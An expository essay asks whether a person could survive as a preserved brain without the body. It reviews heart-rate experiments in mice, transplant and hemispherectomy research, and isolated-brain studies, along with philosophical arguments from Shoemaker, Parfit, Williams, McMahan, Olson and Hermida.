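None of the heartbeat recordings can show that the heart caused the change in perception or thought. To test cause, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, used light to set the heart rate of mice. They used a virus to give the heart muscle a light-sensitive protein, and each mouse wore a vest with a small lamp that shone through the skin of its chest. Each flash triggered a heartbeat. For half a second out of every two seconds, the lamp drove the heart at 900 beats a minute, well above its usual rate. Control mice wore the same vest but didn't have the protein.

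The racing heart didn't seem unpleasant in itself, since the mice spent as much time as the controls on the side of a box where the lamp came on. But on a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, they spent less time in the exposed arms. They also avoided the middle of an open space. The lamp had no such effect when it drove the heart at 660 beats a minute, which is within the normal range.

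The researchers had also trained thirsty mice to press a lever for water. When there was no risk of a shock, mice with racing hearts pressed as readily as the controls. When one press in ten gave a mild shock instead of water, the controls carried on, while the mice with racing hearts slowed down and three of the eight stopped before the end. The controls became this cautious only when the shocks were three times as frequent.

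The results from the harmless box could support Cannon's view that a racing heart isn't fear, and those from the maze could support James's view that the body helps to produce it. Seth's account fits the results better than either, because the same heartbeat had different effects in safe and risky places. The results also show that a bodily change can affect choices, which the recordings of sweating in the Iowa Gambling Task could not show, because here the researchers changed the body first and the choices changed afterwards.

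Hsueh and colleagues then silenced the rear part of the insula while the heart raced. All six mice finished the lever task, compared with one of six whose insula was still working, although they were slower than when there was no risk. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex made no difference. The groups were small and the experimenters knew which mice had the protein, though software tracked the mice in the maze. We also can't tell from the mice's behaviour what they felt.

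Silencing the insula didn't make the mice bolder when their hearts beat normally. The mice needed this part of the insula for a racing heart to affect them fully, but apparently not for ordinary caution.

Camara and colleagues cite some similar evidence from humans. Disgust can disturb the stomach's slow rhythm, and in one experiment a drug that reduced this disturbance also made people less inclined to look away from disgusting things. The drug may have had other effects, but the result suggests that the stomach contributes to disgust as well as reacting to it.

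### Influence and necessity

In *I sync, therefore I am*, Young, Ericson and Schooler (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from such research, arguing that bodily states are a necessary part of conscious states and that a brain in a vat would differ in kind from one in a body. Their main reason is that disturbing the body's rhythms, or the brain's links to them, alters experience, sometimes severely enough to count as a disorder.

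But something can alter an activity without being necessary for it. Loud music can make someone drive badly, even though people can drive well without music. A heart forced to 900 beats a minute sends the brain an alarming signal, which may be worse than sending none. To show necessity, an experimenter would have to remove the signals and find that the self disappeared. The closest human evidence comes from people with severed spinal cords and from Roger, who could feel his heartbeat only through his skin. It suggests that the signals aren't necessary, although all of these people still had other signals.

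Camara and colleagues mention that the brain's response to heartbeats can distinguish conscious from unconscious patients after a coma. This difference could arise because consciousness depends on the response, or because a badly damaged brain responds less to everything, including the heart.

Heartbeats might matter more while the self is still forming. Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, proposes that when a parent looks directly at a baby, the baby's heart rate changes and the baby notices. Over time, the baby could work out that the parent is attending to something, and that the baby is what the parent is attending to. Babies can tell a shape that bounces in time with their heart from one that doesn't, but nobody has tested the later steps. Even if Southgate is right, adults may not need the heartbeat to keep the idea of themselves that it helped create.

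## Replaced organs and isolated brains

Heartbeat experiments alter the signals from a person's own heart, whereas a transplant replaces the heart, and the recipient can report what it is like to live with someone else's. Surgeons connect the new heart's blood vessels but not its nerves, so the brain receives no nerve signals from the heart, at least until some fibres regrow. Sensors in the arteries of the neck still register each pulse.

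### Heart transplants

The earliest careful figures come from an Austrian study of 47 heart recipients, published in 1992. Nigrelli, Lo Monaco and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Heart Transplant Changes and Perceived Donor-Recipient Correspondences*, report that 79% of the recipients noticed no change in their personality. Another 15% had new priorities or preferences but didn't attribute them to the donor. Only three people (6%) thought the new heart had changed them.

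Recent surveys give higher figures. For *My heart will go on*, Wahlers, Laskowski and colleagues (2026) contacted all 1,023 surviving adult patients of a German heart centre who spoke enough German, and analysed answers from 407. About 24% agreed that they sometimes thought the transplanted heart had changed their personality, but 39% disagreed with the statement that it had not influenced their personality. The gap suggests that the wording matters a good deal. Only 3% said the heart felt foreign.

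The highest figure comes from *Personality Changes Associated with Organ Transplants* (Carter, Khoshnaw and colleagues, 2024), in which 42 of 47 respondents (89%) reported at least one change. But Carter and colleagues recruited mainly through Facebook support groups, for a survey openly about personality change, and they acknowledge that people who hadn't changed had less reason to answer. They also counted new tastes in food, films and sport as personality changes. Only eight respondents said their personal identity had changed.

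Half of these respondents had received a kidney, liver or lung, and 88% of them reported changes, compared with 91% of the heart recipients. This suggests that the heart has no special role and that the cause is something transplant patients have in common. Many have been exhausted and close to death for months or years, and then recover much of their strength. They take steroids, which can cause agitation, and often tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug that can make people irritable. Some feel reborn, or guilty that another person died. Any of these could change how someone behaves, and none of the three surveys measured personality before the operation.

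A few researchers have proposed that the heart stores some of the donor's memories or tastes and that a transplant passes them to the recipient. If they were right, brain-only preservation would discard part of the person. The best-known story is that of Claire Sylvia, who received a heart and lungs in 1988 and began to like green peppers and chicken nuggets. The donor's family later told her that he had loved both. The match may be a coincidence, since many people like chicken nuggets, and a match in music, sport or temperament would have seemed just as striking.

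Hou (2024) ran a more systematic test, reported in *Biopsychosocial Effects of Donor Traits on Heart Transplant Recipients*, by interviewing recipients, their families and the donors' families in Taiwan. According to Nigrelli and colleagues, the interviews revealed some similarities in diet, temperament and dreams, but the recipients' personality scores did not correlate reliably with the donors' scores, which were based on ratings by the donors' relatives. Nigrelli and colleagues conclude that nothing published so far shows a transfer of memory or personality. If hearts did carry memory or personality, recipients should also lose whatever their own hearts had stored, but the surveys show no sign of such a loss.

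Recipients also often imagine what their donor was like. German law keeps the donor's identity secret. Of the recipients who described a cause of death to Wahlers and colleagues, 79% assumed an accident, though head injuries account for only about 15% of donor deaths there. A recipient who imagines a young motorcyclist and then feels more reckless may be responding to that image rather than to the organ.

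### Hands and faces

People can see and use a new hand, so it may be harder to accept than a new kidney. In 1998 surgeons in Lyon gave Clint Hallam another man's hand. He later stopped taking his anti-rejection drugs regularly and said that he felt mentally detached from the hand. Surgeons removed it at his request in 2001. His body was rejecting the hand by then, so he may have felt detached as much because of its condition as because it came from someone else.

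Pascal Giraux, Angela Sirigu and colleagues scanned another patient's brain before and after he received two new hands. Within months, the activity that accompanied hand movements had shifted back to roughly its usual place in the motor cortex. An adult brain can evidently take control of a transplanted limb, although this man had once had hands of his own, so his brain was returning to an old arrangement.

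Isabelle Dinoire, who in 2005 received the first partial face transplant, said years later that she saw a mixture of herself and the donor in the mirror. She was describing her appearance and her relationship to the dead donor, and she still spoke as the person who had lost her face. Her remark gives some support to the milder view that particular body parts matter to particular people, but much less to the view that she only partly survived.

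Organ and limb transplant patients keep most of their original bodies, including the organs that send the brain most of its signals. Their cases make it unlikely that a person's identity depends on any one of the transplanted parts, but leave open whether someone could adapt if everything below the neck were replaced in a day.

### Removing half the brain

Surgeons remove most of one brain hemisphere in some children whose severe epilepsy begins there, an operation called hemispherectomy. A team at Johns Hopkins Hospital described 58 such operations in *Why would you remove half a brain?* (1997). According to Macmillan's psychology textbook *Brain plasticity*, the team was "awed" by how well the children had kept their memory, personality and humour. Scientific American's *When Half a Brain Is Better than a Whole One* goes further, stating that the operation has no apparent effect on personality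 or memory.

*The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) reports test results from before and after surgery for 53 of the Johns Hopkins patients. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of them, fell by at least 15 in 11 and rose by at least 15 in eight. Many had low scores before surgery because the disease had already harmed their brains. Parents reported few serious behavioural problems, though the children took part in few social activities. Nobody gave the children a personality test, so the claim that personality survives rests on the impressions of families and doctors, who were comparing a child who had constant seizures and heavy medication with one who often had neither.

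The children were seven on average at surgery, so most had a less settled character to lose than an adult has. In many, the healthy hemisphere had probably taken over some of the damaged one's work before the operation. Discover's *How Does the Brain Work With Half of it Removed?* reports that former patients had stronger links between brain networks in the remaining hemisphere than healthy people did. The neuroscientist Dorit Kliemann could almost forget their condition when she talked with them.

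Reports of personality change after a heart transplant or the loss of half the brain are a poor guide to which part of the body holds a person's character. Taken at face value, they would suggest that a new heart changes more people's personalities than losing half the brain does, which hardly anyone believes. The reports more likely depend on who answers, what the researchers ask and how ill the patient was beforehand.

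Hemispherectomy shows that a child can lose a cerebral hemisphere and still be a subject with memories and a sense of humour. It doesn't test whether the body is necessary, because the remaining hemisphere is still connected to a brainstem and a body.

### Animal brains and heads without their bodies

In the early 1960s Robert White, a neurosurgeon in Cleveland, removed the brains of monkeys and kept them alive for hours by supplying them with blood. The brains used oxygen and sugar and produced electrical activity. White thought they might be conscious, but a brain with no eyes, ears or muscles can't give any sign of it.

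In 1970 he began transplanting whole heads. His team cut off a monkey's head, attached it to the body of another monkey and joined the blood vessels, but did not try to connect the nerves. Some of the heads woke up. They followed moving objects with their eyes, chewed food and tried to bite. They couldn't move or feel their new bodies, which needed a ventilator to breathe. All the animals died within days.

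Much like Sherrington's dogs, these monkeys no longer received bodily signals through the spinal cord or the vagus nerve, and the blood reaching their brains carried another animal's hormones. They were still awake and responsive. A monkey evidently doesn't need its own blood or nerve signals from its own organs to see and track a moving object for a few hours. But the heads kept their faces, tongues and brainstems, so they still had plenty of sensation. Nobody could ask the monkeys how they felt or find out whether they had kept their old temperaments.

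The neuroscientist Brian Levine, writing in the voice of the Grim Reaper, argues in Scientific American's *Just Say No to Head Transplants* that a head on a new body would not be the same person. He points out that the brain forms connections with one body, starting before birth, through nerves, hormones and the immune system, and that these connections shape a person's habits and loves. He expects that any consciousness that returned would be brief and horrific.

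Levine may well be right about the suffering, at least if surgeons tried the operation today. His argument about identity is weaker, because he infers what sustains a character from how it forms. The body may have helped to shape someone's love of running, but that person can still love running after losing their legs. To support his conclusion, Levine would need evidence that the brain's settled connections break down once the original body is gone. People with severed spinal cords don't seem to experience anything like that, although they lose fewer bodily signals than a transplanted head would.

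More recent experiments have focused on keeping brains alive. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues at Yale collected the heads of slaughtered pigs and began pumping a blood substitute through the brains four hours after death. Over the next six hours the small blood vessels responded to drugs again, cells took up sugar and oxygen, and immune cells reacted to a simulated infection. Neurons in slices cut from the brains could still fire, but the brains as a whole showed none of the coordinated electrical activity that goes with consciousness. The researchers had added a drug that dampens neural firing, and they were ready to give an anaesthetic if such activity appeared.

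The pig experiment is relevant to whether brain cells can recover after death, an important question for preservation. It provides no evidence about whether a brain needs a body to be a self, because none of the brains showed any sign of a mind.

In 2023 Juan Pascual and colleagues in Texas used a pump to separate the brain's circulation from the rest of the body's in living pigs. The brain's electrical activity stayed close to normal for up to five hours. The pigs were under anaesthetic throughout, so the experiment tested the blood supply but not whether the pigs could still have experiences.

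A team led by Xiaoshun He in Guangzhou reported in 2024 that isolated pig brains recovered better from a loss of blood flow when the circuit supplying them with blood included a living liver. With the liver, some electrical activity returned even after 50 minutes without blood flow. This is direct evidence that a brain benefits from other organs. But the liver helped as part of a machine, so another liver, or perhaps a good enough substitute, could do the same job.

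### Living cortex cut off inside the skull

Surgeons now often treat the same childhood epilepsies with hemispherotomy. They leave the diseased hemisphere in the head with its blood supply intact but cut its connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem. The patient wakes up, talks and goes back to school using the connected side. The disconnected side stays alive for years but cannot cause movement or receive sensations, except that in some cases it is still connected to the nerves of smell.

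Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini proposed in 2020 that such tissue might be an "island of awareness", meaning that it has experiences, perhaps like dreams, that nothing outside can affect or detect. Some philosophers hold that the body and surroundings are part of what consciousness is made of, as well as influences on it. Seth explains in CIFAR's *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (2020) that a conscious island would be a serious problem for this view, because it would have neither a body nor surroundings.

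Consciousness in an isolated hemisphere would be less of a problem for Damasio's or Seth's theories than it might appear, because the hemisphere developed in a living child and could be replaying bodily feelings it learned earlier.

Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned the brains of two children and found organised networks in the disconnected hemisphere. The pattern resembled that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, looked in a larger group for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become active together when people daydream or remember. They could analyse the disconnected side in only eight of their 26 patients, because the others had too much damage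 there. In those eight, activity in these regions still rose and fell together as it does in healthy people, though the usual opposition between this network and others had weakened.

Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, so finding it in the isolated hemisphere is only weak evidence that the hemisphere is conscious.

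Electrical recordings are more informative. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings from ten awake children before surgery with recordings made about seven months to three years afterwards. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and only the rear part of a hemisphere in the other three. The researchers included Bayne, Seth and Massimini, who had earlier proposed the idea of the islands.

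The team measured how quickly the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises:

power ≈ constant × frequency^exponent

With an exponent of −2, activity at double the frequency has a quarter of the power, and with −3 it has an eighth. Slow waves dominate more as the exponent becomes more negative, and in other research the exponent has varied with whether people are awake, asleep or under anaesthetic.

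After surgery, the exponent became more negative on the disconnected side in all ten children. In nine, it fell outside the range found in 44 healthy, awake children, and its average lay between the values for the two deepest stages of sleep. The connected side still looked awake. Half of each child's cortex thus appeared to be deeply asleep while the child watched cartoons or lay in a parent's arms.

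The resemblance to sleep is incomplete. The slow waves were weaker and longer than in real sleep, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus produces. Deep sleep also does not guarantee unconsciousness. People woken from its deepest stage report some experience about 30% of the time, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Colombo and colleagues therefore conclude only that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced.

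This result doesn't show that the self needs a body, because the operation cuts the isolated cortex off from both the body's signals and the brainstem and thalamus, which keep cortex awake. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, but its activity didn't slow, so Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves to the missing input from below the cortex. They can't separate the part of that input that wakes the cortex from the part that carries signals from the body. Brainstem injuries pose the same difficulty for Damasio's theory.

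The hemisphere is therefore a poor model of a revived brain. Brain-only preservation keeps the brainstem and thalamus, as White's head transplants did, and a working revival would have to restart them. The most relevant case would be a whole, awake human brain that had little or no input from a body and could report what that was like, but no such case exists. To report anything, the brain would need some output, and in practice probably some input, so it would not be fully isolated.

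Colombo and colleagues suggest tests that don't require a report. Researchers could stimulate the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its response is, a method that can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. Where the nerves of smell still reach the disconnected side, they could also test whether it responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar odours.

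## Thought experiments about brain transplants, and surveys of what people judge

No surgeon has moved a human brain into a new body, so philosophers have to imagine the operation when they ask whether the person would go with the brain. The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's 1963 book *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity*. In his scenario, surgeons can remove a patient's brain, work on it and put it back. They operate on two men, Brown and Robinson, and accidentally switch their brains. One of the resulting men dies. The other, whom Shoemaker calls Brownson, has Brown's brain in Robinson's body. When Brownson wakes, he is shocked by his appearance, and when he sees Brown's old body he says, "That's me lying there!" He says his name is Brown, recognises Brown's wife, and describes events from Brown's life as his own.

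The argument about survival runs as follows.

1. Brownson has Brown's brain, and with it Brown's memories, beliefs and character.
2. Brownson is Brown with a new body. He isn't Robinson with false memories.
3. Everything in Brownson except the brain came from Robinson, so Brown has survived without the rest of his original body.
4. Brown is an ordinary man, and other people could survive the same operation.
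5. A person can therefore survive without any of his original body except the brain.

Shoemaker stipulates that Brownson thinks and remembers as Brown did. Hermida (2023) points out in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism* that Damasio's theory makes this doubtful. If the self depends on a continuous exchange of signals between brain and organs, cutting the nerves might destroy the self, though she adds that the brain might set up the same exchange with its new organs. The monkey heads that Robert White transplanted woke up, but nobody could tell whether the monkeys' temperaments had survived.

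If the operation works, most readers find it obvious that Brownson is Brown. But Brownson has a complete, living body whenever he is awake, so his case shows at most that the old body is replaceable. He may need bodily feeling as much as anyone does, and he now gets it from Robinson's organs. Williams (1970) says in *The Self and the Future* that nothing in a similar case supports the idea that the person could exist with no body at all.

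The argument also does not show that Brown would be unchanged. If Robinson's thyroid is overactive, Brown may become restless and short-tempered. Williams adds that if two people differed greatly in physique or sex, their friends might struggle to recognise one person's character in the other's movements. A shy man's way of entering a room might look quite different in a wrestler's body.

### Survival as psychological continuity

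In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) offered an explanation of why Brownson should count as Brown. He begins with direct psychological connections. A person has one when he remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief or desire. Parfit calls two stages of a life strongly connected if the number of these connections between them is at least half the number that nearly every actual person has from one day to the next.

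A woman of 60 may have few direct psychological connections with herself at 20. But she is strongly connected to the person she was yesterday, who was strongly connected to the person she was the day before, and so on back to her youth. Parfit calls such an overlapping chain psychological continuity. Under what he calls the psychological criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else at the later time is continuous with the earlier person in the same way.

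This account has advantages over simpler ones. John Locke's view that a person is whoever remembers the earlier experiences implies that nobody can forget anything he has done. Parfit's chain allows for forgetting, and because it includes character and intentions, someone with complete amnesia might survive. The account also explains the verdict on Brownson without appealing to a soul or giving any organ a special status beyond what it does.

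Philosophers who accept the psychological criterion disagree about what must cause psychological continuity. Parfit illustrates this with a machine that records every cell of a traveller's body, destroys the body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica from new matter. The traveller survives if any reliable cause is enough, but not if continuity must have its normal cause, which includes the survival of enough of the same brain. In Brownson's case, both sides can agree that the brain's original owner survives, because enough of the same brain is still there. Someone can therefore reject copying as a way to survive and still think that the body below the neck is replaceable.

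Parfit thought this disagreement mattered less than it seems. He compared an unusual cause of continuity to an artificial eye that gives a blind person normal visual experience. We might refuse to call the result "seeing", but it would be just as good.

The psychological criterion requires that nobody else be continuous with the earlier person because one person's psychology could continue in two people. Suppose surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different head, and both patients wake up with that person's memories and character. They can't both be the original person, since they are two people. Parfit has to say that the original person survives as neither, although he would have survived if one half had failed. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters, and that being continuous with two future people is about as good as ordinary survival. Readers who can't accept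 that have a reason to doubt the psychological criterion.

Parfit's account also gives the new body some importance. The version that requires normal causes doesn't count radical, unwanted changes in character as continuity if they come from abnormal interference, such as tampering with the brain. A new body whose hormones turned a gentle man violent might have a similar effect. His memories, beliefs and plans would still connect him to his past, but the badly matched body could weaken the continuity that a well-matched one would preserve.

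### Tomorrow's pain

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, described one event in two ways and found that he reacted to it in opposite ways. In the first description, a machine swaps the information in the brains of two volunteers, A and B. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that one of the resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. He asks A and B to choose selfishly who gets what.

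Suppose A asks for the money to go to whoever ends up with B's body, and the experimenter agrees. Afterwards, the person with B's body remembers making that choice and is glad of it. It looks as if A and B have exchanged bodies and A chose wisely.

In the second description, somebody tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. You are terrified. He then adds that before the torture he will do one of the following things to you:

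1. He will erase all your memories.
2. He will also change your character.
3. He will give you false memories of an invented life as well.
4. He will make the memories and character fit a real person.
5. He will copy them from that person's brain, leaving the other person as he was.
6. He will do the same, but also put your memories and character into the other person.

Williams thinks that you should still fear the torture after every added change. Pain hardly depends on what someone believes or remembers, and going mad before the torture would only make the prospect worse. The last change affects only somebody else, so it is hard to see how it could make the pain stop being yours. Yet the last case is the same body exchange in which A seemed to survive by leaving his body behind.

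Williams admitted that he found both descriptions convincing. He tentatively advised A to choose torture for the person with B's body, in effect betting that A would still be the person with A's body.

The question may have no answer, since Parfit thinks personal identity can be indeterminate. He compares it to a club that stops meeting, after which some of its members start one with the same name and rules years later. If no rule covers the situation, there may be no fact to discover about whether it is the same club. Williams had already objected that this answer doesn't help a person who fears future pain. He can expect to feel the pain or not, but he can't expect a pain that is neither his nor someone else's. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who has to choose, though it may reflect how fear works more than what people are.

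Williams's case inclines us to identify with the body, but it gives the liver and the lungs no more importance than Shoemaker's did. His machine changes only the information in each brain and leaves the brain in its own head, so anyone who fears the torture fears for a brain and body that are still together. If surgeons moved the brain instead, the torturer would be left with a body that could feel nothing. Someone who identifies with whatever will feel the pain should expect to go with the brain. Williams's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to Parfit's theory, and to the hope that a copy would be enough, than to brain-only preservation.

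### The conscious part of an animal

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan's embodied mind view can accommodate both the Brownson case and the fear of torture. It holds that a person survives as long as enough of the same brain keeps the capacity for consciousness. Brownson is therefore Brown, as Shoemaker thought, because he has Brown's brain. But a person who has lost every memory and trait could still suffer the torture, because the same brain would feel the pain.

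Campbell and McMahan (2016), in *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning*, develop the idea that each of us is part of a human organism. In the simplest version, a person is the working brain areas that are together necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The organism is conscious only because it has a conscious part, much as a car honks because it has a horn.

Campbell and McMahan support this with a real case. Abigail and Brittany Hensel are conjoined twins with two heads and one torso. Each has her own thoughts and character, feels only her own side of the body, and controls the limbs on that side. They have two hearts and two stomachs but share three lungs, one liver, most of the intestines and a single reproductive system. Campbell and McMahan count the twins as two people but one organism. Neither twin has a better claim than the other to be that organism, and if both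 were, they would be the same person. So at least some people are not organisms, and Campbell and McMahan see no reason to think the rest of us are a different kind of thing.

The example is useful because it is real, and it fits the idea that people go where their heads go. But because the twins have two hearts and two stomachs, an opponent can count two overlapping organisms. Campbell and McMahan reply that twins with less duplication are physically possible, but this reply makes the argument rely partly on an imagined case again.

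Parfit later adopted a similar view, that we are the thinking parts of human beings. *On Parfit's View That We Are Not Human Beings* (2015) argues that this is inconsistent with any account on which psychological continuity decides whether we survive, including Parfit's own. The Mars example shows the tension, because a traveller's memories could reach Mars by radio without any part of his brain going there.

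### The case for being an animal

Eric Olson, the best-known defender of animalism, starts from the premise, which is hard to deny, that a human animal is sitting in your chair. It has your brain and behaves exactly as you do, so it ought to be conscious and intelligent. If you are something other than this animal, then two thinkers are reading this sentence. Olson (2016), in *The Remnant-Person Problem*, asks how you could tell which one you are, since any reason you have for thinking you're not the animal is also available to the animal. The simplest solution is that you are the animal, so there is only one thinker.

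Animalism also gives a natural account of the beginning and end of life, since it allows that each of us was once a foetus without thoughts and may one day be a patient in a coma. In his *Précis of The Human Animal*, Olson (2008) objects that philosophers usually ask what it takes for a person to persist as a person, which assumes that each of us must always be a person.

Olson compares moving a brain to moving a liver, in that an organ passes from one animal to another. On this description, Brownson is Robinson with Brown's brain. He wakes up convinced that he is Brown, and is wrong about his name, his job and his wife. Brown stays behind with an empty head. Olson knows that most people find this almost impossible to accept. He replies that they rely on the principle that anyone psychologically continuous with you must be you, and that the double transplant, with half a brain in each of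 two heads, shows this principle to be false. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because someone can trust their own judgement about Brownson without accepting a principle that covers every possible case.

A further problem arises if surgeons keep the brain alive outside the body and it goes on thinking. The brain then seems to be a person, which the philosopher Mark Johnston calls a remnant person. If Brown is the animal left on the table, this person is someone new. It seems odd that surgeons could create a person by cutting away a body and then destroy that person by giving the brain a new one.

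Olson considers several answers, including that the animal left behind does the thinking remotely, and that a detached brain is not an object at all. He admits that his proposals are "a bit wild" but argues that his opponents have a version of the same problem. If Johnston thinks that a detached brain makes up a person, he must explain why the brain in an ordinary head doesn't make up a second, smaller person. McMahan's view avoids this difficulty better than Johnston's, because it holds that the conscious part of the brain was the person all along.

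Other animalists accept that Brown goes with his brain. Francescotti, in *Animalism with Psychology*, proposes that we are animals but can survive a brain transplant if enough psychological continuity remains. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, discusses the related response of questioning whether psychology is irrelevant to an organism's survival. These positions keep the common judgement about Brownson but give up animalism's main reason for thinking that preserving only the brain cannot preserve the person.

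### Moving the whole brain, or only the cerebrum

Hermida, an animalist, argues that the conflict between animalism and the transplant cases disappears once the cases include enough neuroscience. She thinks an organism lasts as long as it can regulate its own life processes. In humans, this regulation depends on the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region above it that controls body temperature and many hormones.

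When surgeons move the whole brain, they move these control centres too. Brown's brainstem would begin to run Robinson's heart and lungs. Hermida concludes that Brown the animal has shrunk to a brain and then acquired new parts, so both the person and the animal survive as Brownson. An animal can lose much of its mass and live if it keeps what its life depends on.

Whether she is right depends on how much of an animal's life the brain controls. *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (McMahan, 1995) describes pregnant women whose whole brains had died. With ventilators and other care, their bodies kept circulating blood and using food for months, long enough for the foetuses to mature. A body that can do this looks very much like a living organism. Olson also cites medical evidence that a human being can survive longer without a brain than without a liver. Hermida replies that the scientific consensus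 still gives the brain an essential role. If she is right, an animalist could expect to survive as a transplanted brain. But if the headless body is the same living animal as before, the transplanted brain is only an organ.

Hermida holds that an organism ceases to exist when it permanently loses the capacity to regulate its life. A stored brain raises another difficulty for her account, because the brain isn't regulating anything. An animalist who agrees with her could reply that the loss is permanent only if nobody ever revives the brain.

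The second transplant moves only the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that stores memories and does most of the reasoning. Suppose surgeons replace Yvonne's cerebrum with Xenia's. Xenia's brainstem stays in her original body and keeps it breathing, while Yvonne's body wakes up with Xenia's memories. Olson's animalism implies that Xenia is the unresponsive patient left behind, but most people would say she is now in Yvonne's body.

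Hermida thinks most people would be wrong. Following Damasio and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, she holds that the brainstem produces the most basic layer of the self, which underlies every experience. Yvonne's brainstem is still in place, so on Hermida's account Yvonne's point of view continues and now includes Xenia's memories. The person Xenia no longer exists, but the sentient animal she was survives without a cerebrum and may still feel pain. Before the operation, Xenia would therefore have a selfish reason to worry about how the nurses will treat the body she leaves behind.

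Hermida cites the rage of cats without a cortex and the responses of children born without one as evidence that such a patient might feel something. She accepts that an adult who lost the cerebrum would probably sleep and wake but not respond meaningfully to anyone. She also acknowledges that most neuroscientists don't share the view that regions below the cortex can produce conscious emotion by themselves.

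Even if that view is correct, Hermida needs another assumption to conclude that Xenia has gone. Damasio's theory implies that a cerebrum needs a brainstem to have experiences, but Xenia's transplanted cerebrum would have Yvonne's brainstem. Hermida must therefore assume that it matters which brainstem the cerebrum has. She has some support for this, because Yvonne's brainstem has been working continuously. But she also describes this basic layer as nearly the same at different times in a life, and it may differ little between people as well. If it contains almost nothing specific to Xenia, it is unclear why replacing it should end her life when replacing her heart would not.

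Hermida's last case tests the same idea without a transplant. A woman loses her whole cerebrum in a car crash, and doctors grow her a new one. She has to learn to walk and talk again, remembers nothing from before, and may have a different personality. Hermida thinks this would clearly be better for her than dying, because the same sentient animal would go on to enjoy life. By Parfit's criterion, hardly anything connects the woman before the crash to the woman after it. The new life would be a good thing, but it is hard to tell whether it would be good for the patient or only for her family and whoever replaced her.

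Brain-only preservation normally includes the brainstem, so it resembles Brown's operation more than Xenia's. If Hermida is right, storing only the cerebrum would not preserve the person, however well it preserved the memories.

### A brain in a vat

Brown's brain gets a new body before he wakes, but in *Descartes' Error*, Damasio considers a brain that never gets one. It floats in a bath of nutrients with its nerves cut, so they carry no signals in or out. He expects it would not have a normal mind, because it would have lost the body loop.

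Damasio then supposes that experimenters supply the cut nerves with the signals a body would have sent. He thinks the brain might then have some sort of mind. But the experimenters would have built a substitute for the body, and in his view their success would confirm that a normal mind needs the kind of input a body provides.

Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson reach a similar conclusion in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010) by asking what the vat would have to do. The brain is constantly active and its needs keep changing, so the vat must adjust the supply of oxygen and sugar, remove waste and hold the temperature steady. It must also respond to what the brain does. When the brain commands the heart to speed up, the vat must send back the signals a faster heart would produce and change the chemistry of the blood to match. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that a vat that managed all this would amount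 to a substitute body rather than a mere container.

This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the vat to suggest that minds have nothing to do with bodies. Several of the transplant arguments also assume that a detached brain can think. McMahan believes this is possible in principle, while Olson says there is "nothing obvious about it" and that somebody ought to argue for it. Cosmelli and Thompson's analysis suggests that the brain could think only with a great deal of help.

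But if a vat that adequately substituted for the body would give a brain a normal mind, the brain doesn't need the body it grew up with. Damasio's thought experiment and Shoemaker's are therefore compatible. In *Cryonics and the importance of body to cognition*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter grants that an emulated brain would also need emulated senses, muscles and hormones, and calls this "haggling over the price".

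A revived person might still lose too much. The substitute would have to get thousands of details right, and Damasio's later theory suggests that only living tissue could produce new feelings. Some people would also miss the particular body they had lost. Another commenter had practised martial arts for years and massage for decades, and wondered how much of that skill was in his muscles and nerves. A third said that he would care a great deal if somebody replaced his memories of his marriage with a standard set, but doubted that he would notice a standard set of memories of living in his body. These two commenters want to preserve different things, and an argument about Brownson can't show that either of them is wrong.

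### What philosophers and other people judge

The transplant argument depends on a judgement about who Brownson is, so it matters how widely people share such judgements. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 7,685 philosophers for their views, and 1,785 replied. On personal identity, about 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19% towards a biological view, and 15% towards the view that identity is a further fact, beyond any physical or psychological continuity. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or found the question unclear.

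About 35% of the philosophers surveyed thought that a person would survive a machine like Parfit's, which destroys the body and builds a new one, and 40% thought that the person would die. For replacing a brain with a digital copy, about 27% chose survival and 54% death. Neither question is about a brain transplant, in which the original brain survives, but the answers suggest that many philosophers who favour a psychological view think a copy is not enough for survival. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and agreement among philosophers is only modest evidence on a question that nobody can test.

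In 2005, Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips asked people about a case closer to Shoemaker's. After an accident, surgeons move the brain of an accountant called Jim into a robot body. People tended to agree that the patient was still Jim if his memories had survived the operation and to disagree if they had not, so the loss of his memories evidently affected their judgments more than the robot body did.

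In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols report five experiments in which people judged how much various changes would affect a person's identity. Changes in moral traits mattered most. Memories mattered fairly strongly, especially emotional ones and those about the person's own life, while changes in perception mattered about as little as changes in physical traits.

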